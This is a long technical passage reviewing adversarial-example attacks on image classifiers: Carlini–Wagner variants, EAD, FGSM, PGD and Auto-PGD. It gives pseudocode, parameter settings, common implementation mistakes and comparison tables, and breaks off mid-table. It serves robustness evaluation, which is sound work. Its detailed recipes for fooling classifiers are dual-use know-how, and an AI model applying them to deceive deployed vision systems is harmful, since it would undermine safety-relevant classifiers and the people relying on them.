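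The mismatch can be larger when the classifier is more confident. Suppose the true class leads by 20 − 50δ, so that the boundary is still at δ = 0.4. The slope of f4 is about 0.0000001 at the original image and 12.5 just before the boundary. With c = 0.5, the objective is 0.25 at δ = 0 and 0.16 at the boundary, so the best solution is an adversarial example. Gradient descent from δ = 0 never reaches it, because the slope of δ² cancels the tiny slope of f4 almost immediately. Descent can reach the boundary only if c exceeds about 140,000, although c = 0.064 would be enough to keep it there.

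The experiments fit this account for f4. When Carlini and Wagner tried constants from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰, the average constant for f4 was 10⁶.

They give the same explanation for f1, where it is less convincing. The slope of the target's cross-entropy with respect to the logit lead is one minus the target's probability. This is close to 1 at the original image and 0.5 at a two-class boundary, so the attack has no flat region to escape. Yet they report slopes for f1 of about 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the adversarial example. Those values would fit the cross-entropy of the *correct* class, but a loss that only lowers the correct class's probability should not reach a random target every time, as f1 did. The results are good evidence against using raw probabilities in the loss, but much weaker evidence against cross-entropy.

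### Three ways to keep pixels valid

L-BFGS-B enforces the box constraint itself, but Adam does not, so the attack needs another way to keep pixels between 0 and 1.

Projection takes an ordinary step and then clips every pixel to the valid range. This can interfere with solvers that use past gradients. If Adam moves a pixel from 0.98 to 1.03, clipping returns it to 1, but Adam's running average still favors increasing it. The next few steps may keep trying to move the pixel above 1 even after the gradient has changed direction.

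Clipping inside the objective lets the variables go out of range but clips the image before computing f. This doesn't interrupt Adam, but a variable can drift to, say, 1.3, where small changes don't affect the clipped image. The gradient of f with respect to that variable is then zero, even if darkening the pixel to 0.9 would help the attack. These zero gradients probably explain the larger perturbations in the experiments.

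The tanh substitution replaces each pixel with a function of a new variable w:

> x + δ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, any w gives a valid pixel, so the solver can search without constraints. Carlini and Wagner describe this change of variables as a smoothed form of clipping that avoids the flat regions.

The substitution still slows changes to pixels near the bounds. A change in w changes the pixel value v at a rate of 2v(1 − v), which is 0.5 for mid-grey, about 0.02 at v = 0.99, and zero at pure black or white. A pure black pixel would need w to be minus infinity, so implementations first shrink the pixel range very slightly. In *l2_attack.py*, the ℓ2 code that accompanied the paper (Carlini, 2016), a black pixel starts at w ≈ −7.6 and has to reach about −2.3 before its brightness is 0.01. Adam typically moves each variable by roughly its learning rate per step, here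 0.01, so this can take a few hundred steps. Short runs are therefore risky on MNIST, where most pixels are black.

Carlini and Wagner chose tanh, although projection with f6 gave slightly shorter perturbations for both random targets and the hardest ones (5.89 against 6.03 for the hardest). An evaluator who finds projection easier to implement can use it with no measurable loss. Carlini later called the attack too complicated, estimating that each refinement improved it by about 5%, and wrote that plain projected gradient descent was better because it was simpler. That is a good argument when the aim is to break a defence, which often requires adapting the attack, but several 5% improvements are worth having when the aim is to measure the smallest distance.

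### Adam and random starts

In Carlini and Wagner's tests, Adam converged to 95% of the optimum within 1,000 steps in 92% of cases, but they still ran 10,000 steps. Running hundreds of attacks at once on a graphics processor made their ℓ2 attack 10 to 100 times faster.

Random starts reduce the risk of stopping at a poor local minimum. If the closest adversarial example so far is at distance r, the attack samples new starting points uniformly from the ball of radius r around the original image and runs gradient descent from each. In hundreds of dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume is close to its surface, so almost every new start is about as far from the original as the closest example so far. In an earlier version of the paper, Carlini and Wagner report that multiple starts shortened the perturbations by 12% on average, more than most of the other refinements did.

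Carlini's code begins every run at the original image, so anyone who wants the extra 12% has to add random starts.

### The procedure in full

The pseudocode below follows Carlini's code for one image and one target, with pixels rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

```
input: image x, target t, confidence κ = 0
w_start ← arctanh(0.9999995 · (2x − 1))
c ← 0.001;  low ← 0;  high ← none
best ← none;  best_distance ← infinity

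repeat 9 times:
    w ← w_start;  reset Adam;  success ← false
    repeat 10,000 times:
        image    ← (tanh(w) + 1) / 2
        Z        ← logits(image)
        deficit  ← (largest Z[i] with i ≠ t) − Z[t]
        distance ← sum of (image − x)²
        if deficit ≤ −κ:
            success ← true
            if distance < best_distance:
                best ← image;  best_distance ← distance
        objective ← distance + c · max(deficit, −κ)
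        w ← Adam step on objective, learning rate 0.01
    if success:  high ← c
    else:        low ← c
    if high is none:  c ← 10 · c
    else:             c ← (low + high) / 2

return best, square root of best_distance
```

The attack multiplies c by ten until it succeeds, then bisects. In the 2 − 5δ example, with an exact solver, it would fail at c = 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 and succeed at c = 1. Bisection would then try 0.55, 0.325, 0.2125, 0.156 and 0.184. Only 0.156 fails, and the other four return the same δ = 0.4 as c = 1. On a real network the later runs do help, for the reasons given above.

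The code saves the successful image closest to the original across all steps of all runs. This is essential with f6 because, once the image is classified as the target, f6 has no gradient and the distance term moves the image back towards the original until the label changes again. The image keeps crossing the decision boundary, so the last step of a run may well have the wrong label.

For an untargeted attack, the code replaces the deficit with the true class's logit minus the largest other logit. This needs only one search, but the search moves toward whichever class is currently closest in logits, which may not be the closest in distance.

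### Asking for a more confident error

The parameter κ, which Carlini and Wagner call confidence, sets how many logits the target must win by. The loss becomes

> f(x + δ) = max(best other Z − Z of t, −κ)

With κ = 0, the attack behaves as it does with f6. With a positive κ, the loss keeps falling past the decision boundary until the target class's logit exceeds every other logit by κ. In the example, the attack stops at δ = (2 + κ)/5, which is 0.4 for κ = 0, 0.6 for κ = 1 and 1 for κ = 3.

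An evaluator measuring the smallest distance should leave κ at zero. Larger values are for making examples that transfer to another network. Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks on separate halves of the training data, attacked one, and tested the resulting examples on the other. The transfer rate rose linearly as κ increased from 0, reaching close to 100% at κ = 20. When the second network used defensive distillation, reaching the same rate took κ = 40. This supports the earlier explanation that L-BFGS examples transfer poorly because a minimum-norm attack stops too close to the first network's boundary.

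These values of κ do not carry over to other models, because κ is measured in logits. If a network's logits are ten times larger, κ = 20 requires a lead only a tenth as large relative to the logits' scale.

### Rounding to whole pixel values

The attack treats each pixel value as a continuous number, but an ordinary image file stores it as one of 256 levels. Carlini and Wagner solve the continuous problem, multiply by 255 and round to the nearest whole number. If rounding makes the attack fail, they run a greedy search that changes one pixel value at a time, and this search always succeeded. Their reported success rates are all for rounded images.

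Rounding had little effect on earlier attacks because their perturbations were large. The Carlini–Wagner perturbations are much smaller, especially on large images. The paper's mean distance for the easiest target on MNIST is 1.36, which is about 12 levels per pixel if the change is spread evenly. The mean is 0.17 for CIFAR-10, or roughly one level, and 0.32 over 268,203 values for ImageNet, or about a sixth of a level. Rounding would erase an evenly spread perturbation of the ImageNet size. Real perturbations are uneven, so some of the change survives, but rounding may still undo the misclassification.

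Carlini's code returns continuous values and leaves rounding to the user. Rounding is appropriate if the evaluator wants to measure attacks that someone could save to a file, but not if the aim is to study the classifier as a mathematical function. A comparison between attacks should round all of their outputs or none.

### Results against DeepFool and L-BFGS

For Euclidean distance, the main competitor in the paper is DeepFool, an untargeted attack by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. DeepFool treats the network as linear around the current image. For each wrong class, it divides the true class's lead over that class by the length of the lead's gradient, which estimates the distance to the boundary between them. It moves to the nearest estimated boundary and repeats until the label changes. On the 2 − 5δ example, it reaches the boundary in one step, since 2/5 = 0.4. DeepFool cannot aim for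 a chosen label, as Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2018) point out in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*.

Carlini and Wagner ran both attacks on the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, and on 1,000 ImageNet images that Inception v3 classified correctly. Both always succeeded. The table gives mean Euclidean distances.

| Dataset | DeepFool, any wrong label | Carlini–Wagner, any wrong label | Carlini–Wagner, random target | Carlini–Wagner, hardest target |
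|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.11 | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| ImageNet | 0.91 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |

For ImageNet, the last column uses the class the network considered least likely. DeepFool's perturbations were five times as long as the Carlini–Wagner ones on CIFAR-10, nearly three times as long on ImageNet, and about 1.6 times as long on MNIST. The MNIST result falls short of the two- to tenfold improvement the paper claims for its ℓ0 and ℓ2 attacks.

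DeepFool also uses far less computation. It stops at the first wrong label and doesn't try to shorten the perturbation. On the two small datasets, the Carlini–Wagner attack ran a full search for each of the nine wrong classes and kept the closest result. According to the paper, its ℓ2 attack is typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier attacks. The table therefore shows that DeepFool's distances were loose upper bounds, but not which attack finds shorter perturbations for the same amount of computation.

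The CIFAR-10 averages may also include some zeros, because the network was 85% accurate and an image it already misclassifies needs no change when any wrong label counts as success. Excluding those images would raise both averages by about the same proportion, so the fivefold gap would remain.

The average MNIST distance for a random target is 1.76 here, but it was 3.47 for f6 with tanh in the loss study. The paper does not explain the difference. Each set of figures can be used to compare the attacks within it, but a new result should not be compared with whichever set makes it look better.

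L-BFGS is missing from these final results. The earlier version of the paper included it, using random targets and Carlini and Wagner's own implementation where no published figures existed.

| Dataset | L-BFGS distance | L-BFGS success | Carlini–Wagner distance | Carlini–Wagner success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.24 | 100% | 1.51 | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.13 | 83% | 0.31 | 100% |
| ImageNet | 0.80 | 82% | 0.37 | 100% |

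It is hard to know what caused the tenfold gap on CIFAR-10, because the two attacks differ in loss, solver and box method, and the L-BFGS settings are not in the paper. Nothing limited the size of the perturbation, so a failure rate of 17% or 18% suggests a problem with the search over c or with the solver, not images that were impossible to attack. The loss was probably part of the problem too, since Carlini and Wagner found that L-BFGS stopped failing on defensively distilled networks when they replaced its loss with their own.

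### Settings, common mistakes and their symptoms

Implementations differ widely in how many optimization steps they run. Carlini's code tries 9 values of c with 10,000 steps each, or 90,000 steps in total. Perceptron Robustness Benchmark, a software library, defaults to 5 values of c starting at 0.01, with a learning rate of 0.005 and up to 1,000 steps each, or at most 5,000 in total. Two evaluations that both report using "the Carlini–Wagner attack" may therefore differ by a factor of 18 in the number of steps. Papernot and colleagues advise publishing the library version and every parameter along with the results.

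The number of values of c tried also matters. Starting from 0.01 and multiplying by ten, five runs reach at most c = 100. If the attack first succeeds at c = 1, only two runs remain for bisection. Papernot and colleagues mention fixing c to save time. With f6, a large fixed c is reasonable for quickly checking that adversarial examples exist, but it is a poor way to measure the smallest distance.

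A lower learning rate gives more precise results if the run is long enough, but with a fixed number of steps it can leave the attack short of the boundary. The learning rate is therefore not a strict trade-off between strength and speed, which is how the instructions that Carlini (2016) published with the code describe every parameter. Doubling the steps on a small sample of images is a sensible check. If the distances fall noticeably, the original run was too short.

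Carlini's instructions also require a model that returns logits. Many models end with a softmax, and passing their output to the attack turns f6 into f2, a loss with which the attack succeeded on only 44% of random targets when using tanh. The attack still runs without an error, so the mistake is easy to miss.

The pixel range can cause similar problems. Carlini's code is written for pixels between −0.5 and 0.5. If the input runs from 0 to 1, every pixel above 0.5 becomes an invalid number when converted to w, and the attack fails. Failed attacks return an array of zeros, which is a uniform grey image in the −0.5 to 0.5 range. An evaluator who doesn't check labels could include the distances to these grey images in the average. With pixels from 0 to 255, squared distances are 65,025 times larger, so c would have to be 65,025 times larger too. Perceptron Robustness Benchmark avoids this by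 rescaling the distance to the pixel range.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Many failures, with c still rising at the end | Softmax outputs in place of logits, or too few values of c | Remove the softmax; try more values of c |
| Uniform grey images | Failed attacks, often from a wrong pixel range | Rescale the pixels; count these as failures |
| Distances of exactly zero | True labels passed as targets, targets passed to an untargeted attack, or images already misclassified | Check the labels and the targeted setting |
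| Distances far below published ones | Squared distance reported as distance: 0.33 becomes 0.11 | Take the square root |
| Many results still have the original label | The code kept the last step instead of the best success | Save the shortest success at every step |
| Distances fall when the run is longer | Too few steps or too low a learning rate | Lengthen the run until distances settle |
| Labels revert after saving the images | Rounding to 256 levels | Round inside the evaluation, then repair with a greedy search |
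| Distances are larger than expected and the target wins by a wide margin | κ is above zero | Set κ to zero |

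## Carlini–Wagner attacks for other distances

Squared Euclidean distance suits gradient descent because its slope for each pixel is twice that pixel's change. Every changed pixel gets a pull back towards its original value, and larger changes get a stronger pull. Other norms give the solver less to work with:

- ℓ∞ has a slope only for the pixel with the largest change.
- ℓ0 has a slope of zero for every changed pixel, because a pixel counts as changed whether it moves by 0.4 or by 0.001.
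- ℓ1 has a slope of the same size for every changed pixel, but it has a kink at zero, where a sparse perturbation needs most pixels to be.

Carlini and Wagner wrote separate algorithms for ℓ∞ and ℓ0, and *EAD* (Chen, Sharma and colleagues, 2017) added one for ℓ1. All three keep the margin loss and change how the attack handles distance.

### Limiting the largest change

Carlini and Wagner first tried to minimise c·f(x + δ) + ‖δ‖∞ directly, with very poor results. Suppose two pixels have changed by 0.500 and 0.490, and raising either change by one unit would lower c·f by 0.4. The distance term has a slope of 1 for the first pixel and 0 for the second. With a step size of 0.02, the first pixel's change falls by 0.02 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.012, to 0.488, while the second's rises by 0.008, to 0.498. The second pixel now has the larger change, so the next step lowers it and raises the first. This alternation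 continues, and the largest change falls by only 0.002 per step. In a real image with hundreds of pixels near the maximum, each step may reduce one of them and increase all the others.

The repair is to penalise every pixel whose change exceeds a threshold τ:

> minimise c·f(x + δ) + Σᵢ max(|δᵢ| − τ, 0)

With τ = 0.45, both pixels in the example fall by 0.012 on the first step. After four steps the largest change is 0.452, compared with 0.492 under the original penalty.

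The formula in the paper omits the absolute value, so it would not penalise large negative changes. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) gives the correct version.

The full attack works as follows:

1. Start with τ = 1 and a very small c.
2. Minimise the objective. If the attack fails, double c and try again, giving up if c passes a fixed limit.
3. If every pixel's change is below τ, save the result, multiply τ by 0.9 and return to step 2, starting from the perturbation just found.
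4. Otherwise, stop and return the last saved result.

Starting at τ = 1 wastes time on colour images. Reducing τ to 0.013, the average perturbation size for random targets on CIFAR-10, takes about 42 reductions. An implementation could skip many of them by setting τ just below the largest change in the latest successful perturbation. Because each reduction multiplies τ by 0.9, the result can be up to 11% larger than the smallest perturbation the solver could have found.

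Searching a full grid of c and τ takes far more computation. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* tries 8 values of c and 30 of τ on MNIST, with up to 2,000 iterations for each pair, or up to 480,000 per image. It therefore tests only 100 images.

Some libraries use the same name for a different algorithm. The "C&W LInf" attack in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) is a fixed-radius attack with a margin loss. It uses a change of variables to keep every pixel within a user-chosen radius ε of its original value, and searches within that limit for an input that the model misclassifies.

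### Was the ℓ∞ attack "never worse"?

For ℓ∞, Carlini and Wagner compared their attack mainly with iterative gradient sign, which takes repeated signed gradient steps within a radius. They searched for the smallest radius at which it succeeded. The table gives the mean largest change, with success rates below 100% in brackets.

| Dataset | Target | Carlini–Wagner | Iterative gradient sign |
|---|---|---|---|
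| MNIST | Easiest | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| MNIST | Random | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| MNIST | Hardest | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-10 | Easiest | 0.0092 | 0.0078 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random | 0.013 | 0.014 |
| CIFAR-10 | Hardest | 0.019 | 0.023 |
| ImageNet | Any wrong label | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| ImageNet | Random | 0.006 | 0.01 (99%) |
| ImageNet | Least likely | 0.01 | 0.03 (98%) |

For ℓ∞, the new attack did better than earlier ones in seven of the nine comparisons and tied in one, but on CIFAR-10's easiest targets its perturbations were 18% larger. The coarse steps in τ can explain an increase of at most 11%. The claim in the paper's abstract that its attacks are "often much more effective (and never worse)" than earlier ones is therefore wrong for ℓ∞. The evaluation section makes a weaker claim, that the ℓ∞ results are "comparable in quality" to earlier work, with a higher success rate.

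The threefold gap on ImageNet's least likely targets may be partly due to the competing attack's settings. Carlini and Wagner fixed its step at 1/256, or 0.0039, which is large when the whole perturbation needs to be about 0.01. Chen and colleagues later attacked the same type of network with steps a tenth of the radius. Their version always succeeded, with a mean perturbation of 0.019 for the hardest of nine random targets. Those targets are probably easier than the least likely class, so the two figures are only loosely comparable.

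Carlini and Wagner also write that they can give an ImageNet image any desired label by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel. Flipping that bit changes a pixel value by one level out of 255, or 0.004, which matches the average change they needed when any wrong label would do. Random targets needed 0.006 on average, about one and a half levels, and the least likely targets needed two and a half levels, so the claim cannot hold for every image and target.

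### Changing as few pixels as possible

The standard ℓ0 attack at the time was the Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack (JSMA), which Nicolas Papernot and colleagues published in 2016. JSMA uses gradients to find pairs of pixels that would raise the target's score and lower the combined score of the other classes, then picks the pair with the largest product of the two effects. It sets both pixels to their maximum value and repeats until the label changes or it reaches a limit on the number of changed pixels. *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* (2018) describes variants that lower pixels instead. JSMA-Z computes the scores from logits, and JSMA-F computes them from probabilities. According to Yuan and colleagues, the original attack succeeded 97% of the time while changing 4.02% of the input values.

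The Carlini–Wagner ℓ0 attack starts with every pixel allowed to change and removes pixels from that set one by one, whereas JSMA starts with no changed pixels and adds more. The ℓ0 attack runs the ℓ2 attack, finds the pixel that contributes least to the error, freezes it at its original value, and runs the ℓ2 attack again on the rest. It repeats this until the ℓ2 attack fails, then returns the last successful adversarial example.

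In an example with a three-pixel image, the true class leads the target by 2 − 4δ₁ − 2δ₂ − δ₃, where δᵢ is the change to pixel i. A pixel's contribution is its change multiplied by its effect per unit of change.

| Pixels still allowed | Smallest ℓ2 perturbation | Contributions | Euclidean length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.38, 0.19, 0.10 | 1.52, 0.38, 0.10 | 0.44 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.40, 0.20 | 1.60, 0.40 | 0.45 |
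| 1 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.50 |

The attack freezes pixel 3, then pixel 2, and ends with one changed pixel. The perturbation's Euclidean length rises each time because fewer pixels must produce the same change in the classifier's output. If pixel 1 had started at 0.6, it could only have risen by 0.4, so the attack would have had to change pixel 2 as well.

When Carlini and Wagner froze the pixel with the smallest change instead of the one with the smallest contribution, the final ℓ0 distance was 1.5 times as high.

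The paper scores each pixel by multiplying its change by the gradient of f, then freezes the pixel with the lowest score. Since f falls as the attack progresses, helpful pixels have negative scores, so this rule taken literally would freeze the most useful pixel. Reversing the sign of the score fixes this. With κ = 0, f also has no gradient once the image is classified as the target, so an implementation should take the gradient of the logit difference itself, without cutting it off at zero.

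For each ℓ2 run, the attack starts with c at about 0.0001 and doubles it until the run succeeds, giving up if c reaches about 10¹⁰. It uses the previous solution as a warm start. Because the attack removes pixels greedily, it can end with a set from which it cannot remove another pixel, even if a different, smaller set exists.

### How much the ℓ0 attack improved on JSMA

The table gives the mean number of changes on the two smaller datasets. Every attack succeeded on every image, except that JSMA-Z had a 98% success rate on MNIST's hardest targets.

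| Dataset | Target | Carlini–Wagner | JSMA-F | JSMA-Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Easiest | 8.5 | 17 | 20 |
| MNIST | Random | 16 | 45 | 56 |
| MNIST | Hardest | 33 | 100 | 180 |
| CIFAR-10 | Easiest | 5.9 | 25 | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random | 13 | 110 | 58 |
| CIFAR-10 | Hardest | 24 | 240 | 150 |

The better version of JSMA changed two to six times as many pixels as the Carlini–Wagner ℓ0 attack. "Never worse" is therefore accurate for ℓ0, where the Carlini–Wagner attack has a much larger advantage than it does for ℓ∞.

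On ImageNet, the Carlini–Wagner attack changed an average of 48 pixels to reach any wrong label, 410 to reach a random target and 5,200 (about 6% of the image) to reach the least likely label. Carlini and Wagner list JSMA's success rate on ImageNet as 0% because the full attack required too much computation to run on images this large. Searching all pairs of the 268,203 input values would take roughly 70 billion operations per step, and JSMA's success rate dropped sharply when they left out the pair search.

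Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, tested the published Carlini–Wagner code on 100 images per dataset. On CIFAR-10 they found a similar advantage for the Carlini–Wagner attack, which changed 1.9% to 2.4% of pixels, depending on the target, while JSMA changed 7.9% to 9.8%. On MNIST both attacks changed roughly 5% to 6% of pixels, but JSMA succeeded on only 71% of images for one choice of target and 48% for the other, and its average excludes the failures. JSMA's limit on changed pixels probably caused many of these failures, since Carlini and Wagner counted every success regardless of how many pixels changed.

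The new attack also took much longer. Xu and colleagues measured these times in seconds per image on one graphics card.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner ℓ2 | 0.3–0.4 | 10–12 | 21–29 |
| Carlini–Wagner ℓ∞ | 50–51 | 225 | 211–269 |
| Carlini–Wagner ℓ0 | 69–75 | 367–426 | 608–979 |
| JSMA | 0.8–1.0 | 8–14 | Not run |

The ℓ0 attack was 30 to 90 times slower than JSMA, although Carlini and Wagner reported a difference of only 2 to 10 times. They had made their own copy of JSMA 50 times faster, which would widen the gap, so differences in hardware and implementation must also matter. They also say the ℓ∞ attack is about as fast as their ℓ2 attack with a single start. The difference in the table is much larger, partly because their ℓ2 code attacks many images at once and their ℓ0 and ℓ∞ code does not.

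### The elastic-net attack for ℓ1

The ℓ1 norm is a compromise between counting changes and measuring their size. It favours perturbations that leave most pixels alone, but gradient-based methods can handle it more easily than ℓ0. Chen and colleagues add it to the Carlini–Wagner objective:

> minimise c·f(x + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² over δ, subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

This mixture of ℓ1 and squared ℓ2 is called an elastic net, and the attack is called EAD. Setting β to zero gives the ordinary ℓ2 problem.

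Plain gradient descent rarely returns a pixel to exactly its original value, because a step towards that value usually overshoots. EAD therefore takes a gradient step on the loss and the ℓ2 term, then handles the ℓ1 term in a shrinkage step. This step sets pixel changes of magnitude β or less to zero and shrinks larger ones by β. With β = 0.1, changes of 0.25, −0.04 and −0.30 become 0.15, 0 and −0.20. The attack then clips the pixels to the valid range. It also uses momentum, computing the next gradient slightly ahead of the current image in the direction of its last move.

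Chen and colleagues report that changing β has little effect on the attack with the tanh substitution. On MNIST with random targets, raising β from 0 to 0.01 lowered the tanh version's ℓ1 distance from 22.46 to 22.27, while EAD's fell from 22.63 to 13.56. But EAD applies a stronger ℓ1 penalty at the same β, because its shrinkage step uses a threshold of β instead of the standard β times the step size. At the initial step size of 0.01, its penalty is a hundred times as strong as in the printed objective, and it grows as the step size shrinks. EAD at β = 0.0001 is therefore a closer match for the tanh version at β = 0.01, and it gave an ℓ1 distance of 20.98. Shrinkage still did better, but much of the reported gap probably came from the stronger penalty.

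EAD saves every successful image and chooses one at the end. The elastic-net rule picks the image with the lowest β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂², and the ℓ1 rule picks the one with the lowest ℓ1 distance. With the default β of 0.001, the ℓ1 part of the elastic-net score on MNIST is about 0.02, and the ℓ2 part is about 4. The ℓ1 rule is therefore the better choice for measuring ℓ1 distance, as in this table of mean distances for random targets.

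| Dataset | ℓ1: EAD | ℓ1: Carlini–Wagner ℓ2 | ℓ1: iterative gradient | ℓ2: EAD | ℓ2: Carlini–Wagner ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 14.1 | 22.5 | 32.9 | 2.21 | 1.97 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.1 | 13.6 | 17.5 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| ImageNet | 40.9 | 232 | 526 (77% success) | 1.60 | 0.71 |

EAD found perturbations with a smaller ℓ1 distance than the Carlini–Wagner ℓ2 attack, by 37% on MNIST and 82% on ImageNet, but their Euclidean distance was larger. The iterative gradient attack for ℓ1 is a weak baseline because it rescales the ordinary gradient to a chosen ℓ1 length, which spreads the change over many pixels instead of concentrating it. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the ℓ2 version of this attack reached lower ℓ1 distances than the ℓ1 version.

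The default β is also not the best for measuring ℓ1 distance. On CIFAR-10 with the ℓ1 rule, raising β from 0.001 to 0.005 lowered the distance from 6.1 to 5.2, but raising it to 0.05 increased the distance to 6.6. β is worth tuning on a small sample, and again if the step size changes.

### When to use each version

Carlini and Wagner advise defenders to focus on ℓ2 because, they argue, a defence that stops their ℓ2 attack will also stop their ℓ0 and ℓ∞ attacks. Later results for ℓ1 suggest that robustness in one norm does not fully carry over to another. When Chen and colleagues retrained an MNIST network on Carlini–Wagner ℓ2 examples, the ℓ2 distance needed for that attack rose by 25%, but the ℓ1 distance needed for EAD rose by only 10%. Retraining on EAD examples raised the ℓ1 distance for EAD by 21%. An evaluator who cares about a particular norm should run an attack designed for it.

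For ℓ∞, projected gradient attacks combined with a search over the radius have replaced the Carlini–Wagner attack. Cinà and colleagues place the ℓ∞ Carlini–Wagner attack among the five worst ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, but it is still useful for reproducing older results or checking a few images on which a projected attack behaved oddly.

For ℓ0, the newer σ-zero attack leads the same benchmark on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Cinà and colleagues give no ℓ0 score for either JSMA or the Carlini–Wagner attack, so it is unclear how much σ-zero improves on them. The freezing procedure can still help as a final step, by testing whether a faster attack changed any pixels unnecessarily.

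EAD has held up better. It ranks fifth for ℓ1 on both datasets, so it is a reasonable addition to a pool of attacks, though not the best choice if an evaluator runs only one. Its examples also transfer well between networks. In Chen and colleagues' MNIST tests with random targets, up to 98.6% of EAD examples made on an ordinary network also fooled a defensively distilled one, compared with 87.4% for the Carlini–Wagner ℓ2 attack. For the hardest targets, the figures were 87% and 30.5%.

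## Running projected gradient attacks and searching for the smallest radius

A projected gradient attack has no penalty weight to tune, but measuring a distance with one takes several runs at different radii.

### From one signed step to many

The simplest fixed-radius attack is the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step:

> x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) derives the fast gradient sign method by treating the loss as linear near the image. A linear loss rises by the sum of each pixel's change times its gradient. If no pixel may change by more than ε, the largest rise comes from moving every pixel by the full ε in the direction of its gradient's sign. For a gradient of (2, −0.5, 0.1) and ε = 0.1, the perturbation is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) and the loss rises by 0.26. Small effects add up over many pixels.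 For a 784-pixel MNIST image with an average gradient magnitude of 0.01, the loss rises by 1.96 at ε = 0.25.

The method is exact for logistic regression, where the logit is linear in the pixels. A logistic classifier that distinguishes 3s and 7s had an error rate of 1.6%, which the method raised to 99% at ε = 0.25. A neural network's loss is roughly linear only over short distances, so the gradient at the original image can be a poor guide to how the loss changes over a step of size ε.

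Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Their basic iterative method, also known as iterative gradient sign, moves each pixel value by one level out of 255 per step, then clips it to stay within the radius ε of its original value and within the valid range. On a scale from 0 to 1, a pixel that starts at 0.95 with ε = 0.1 can end anywhere from 0.85 to 1. The number of steps is the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, with ε measured in levels, which gives 10 steps for ε = 8. A pixel needs 8 of those steps to move the full radius, which leaves few for changing direction.

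One-step attacks can make a network look far more robust than it is. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on one-step adversarial examples, and its error rate under the one-step attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) later found in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that networks trained this way at large radii had overfitted to one-step examples and had no robustness to attacks with more steps.

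### Setting up PGD

The attack that Mądry and colleagues call PGD starts from a random point within the radius and repeats

> x′ ← Π(x′ + α · d)

Here α is the step size, d is the step direction, and Π is the projection that brings the image back within the radius and the box. For ℓ∞, d is the sign of the gradient. For ℓ2, it is the gradient divided by its Euclidean length, so every step has length α however steep the loss is. A targeted attack subtracts the step instead of adding it, to lower the loss for the target label (*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, 2025).

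The ℓ∞ projection clips each pixel's change to between −ε and ε. The ℓ2 projection scales any perturbation longer than ε down to length ε and leaves others unchanged. With ε = 0.25, a perturbation of (0.3, −0.4) becomes (0.25, −0.25) under ℓ∞ and (0.15, −0.2) under ℓ2. Clipping to the box afterwards cannot push the image outside the radius, because it only moves pixels closer to their original values.

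The step size and the number of steps should be chosen together, because a pixel may have to move from one edge of its allowed ℓ∞ range to the other, a distance of 2ε. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) uses a step of 2.5ε divided by the number of steps, so the steps add up to slightly more than that distance. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 8 levels and steps of 2 levels. Seven steps cover 14 of the 16 levels, so some pixels cannot cross the whole range. Increasing the number of steps from 7 to 20 lowered the network's accuracy from 50.0% to 45.8%.

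Restarts repeat the attack from new random points, and the attack succeeds on an image if any run does. The table gives results for Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network at ε = 0.3; lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Steps per run | Runs | Queries per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 80 | 93.2% |
| 100 | 1 | 200 | 91.8% |
| 40 | 20 | 1,600 | 90.4% |
| 100 | 20 | 4,000 | 89.3% |

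Fifty times as many queries lowered the accuracy by 3.9 percentage points. "PGD accuracy" therefore means little without the number of steps and restarts.

### How Auto-PGD chooses its step size

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that PGD with a fixed step size soon stops improving, often at a loss well below what it could have reached. Their replacement, Auto-PGD, starts with a large step of 2ε and shrinks it when progress slows. The evaluator chooses only the number of steps.

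Each move combines 75% of a new projected gradient step with 25% of the previous move, and the attack projects the result again. This momentum steadies the early moves, when the steps are large.

The attack reviews its progress at fixed checkpoints. In a run of 100 steps, they fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size at a checkpoint in either of two cases:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
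- The last checkpoint left the step size unchanged, and the best loss has not improved since.

After halving the step size, the attack returns to the image with the highest loss so far. If it halves the step at each of the first seven checkpoints, the step shrinks from 2ε to ε/64. Checkpoints are further apart in a longer run, so the attack explores with large steps for longer before concentrating on one region.

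Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on 43 networks trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. Every attack used 100 steps and five restarts. The table gives the networks' average accuracy under Auto-PGD and under the most consistently strong version of PGD, which used momentum and a step size of ε/4.

| Loss | PGD, fixed step | Auto-PGD |
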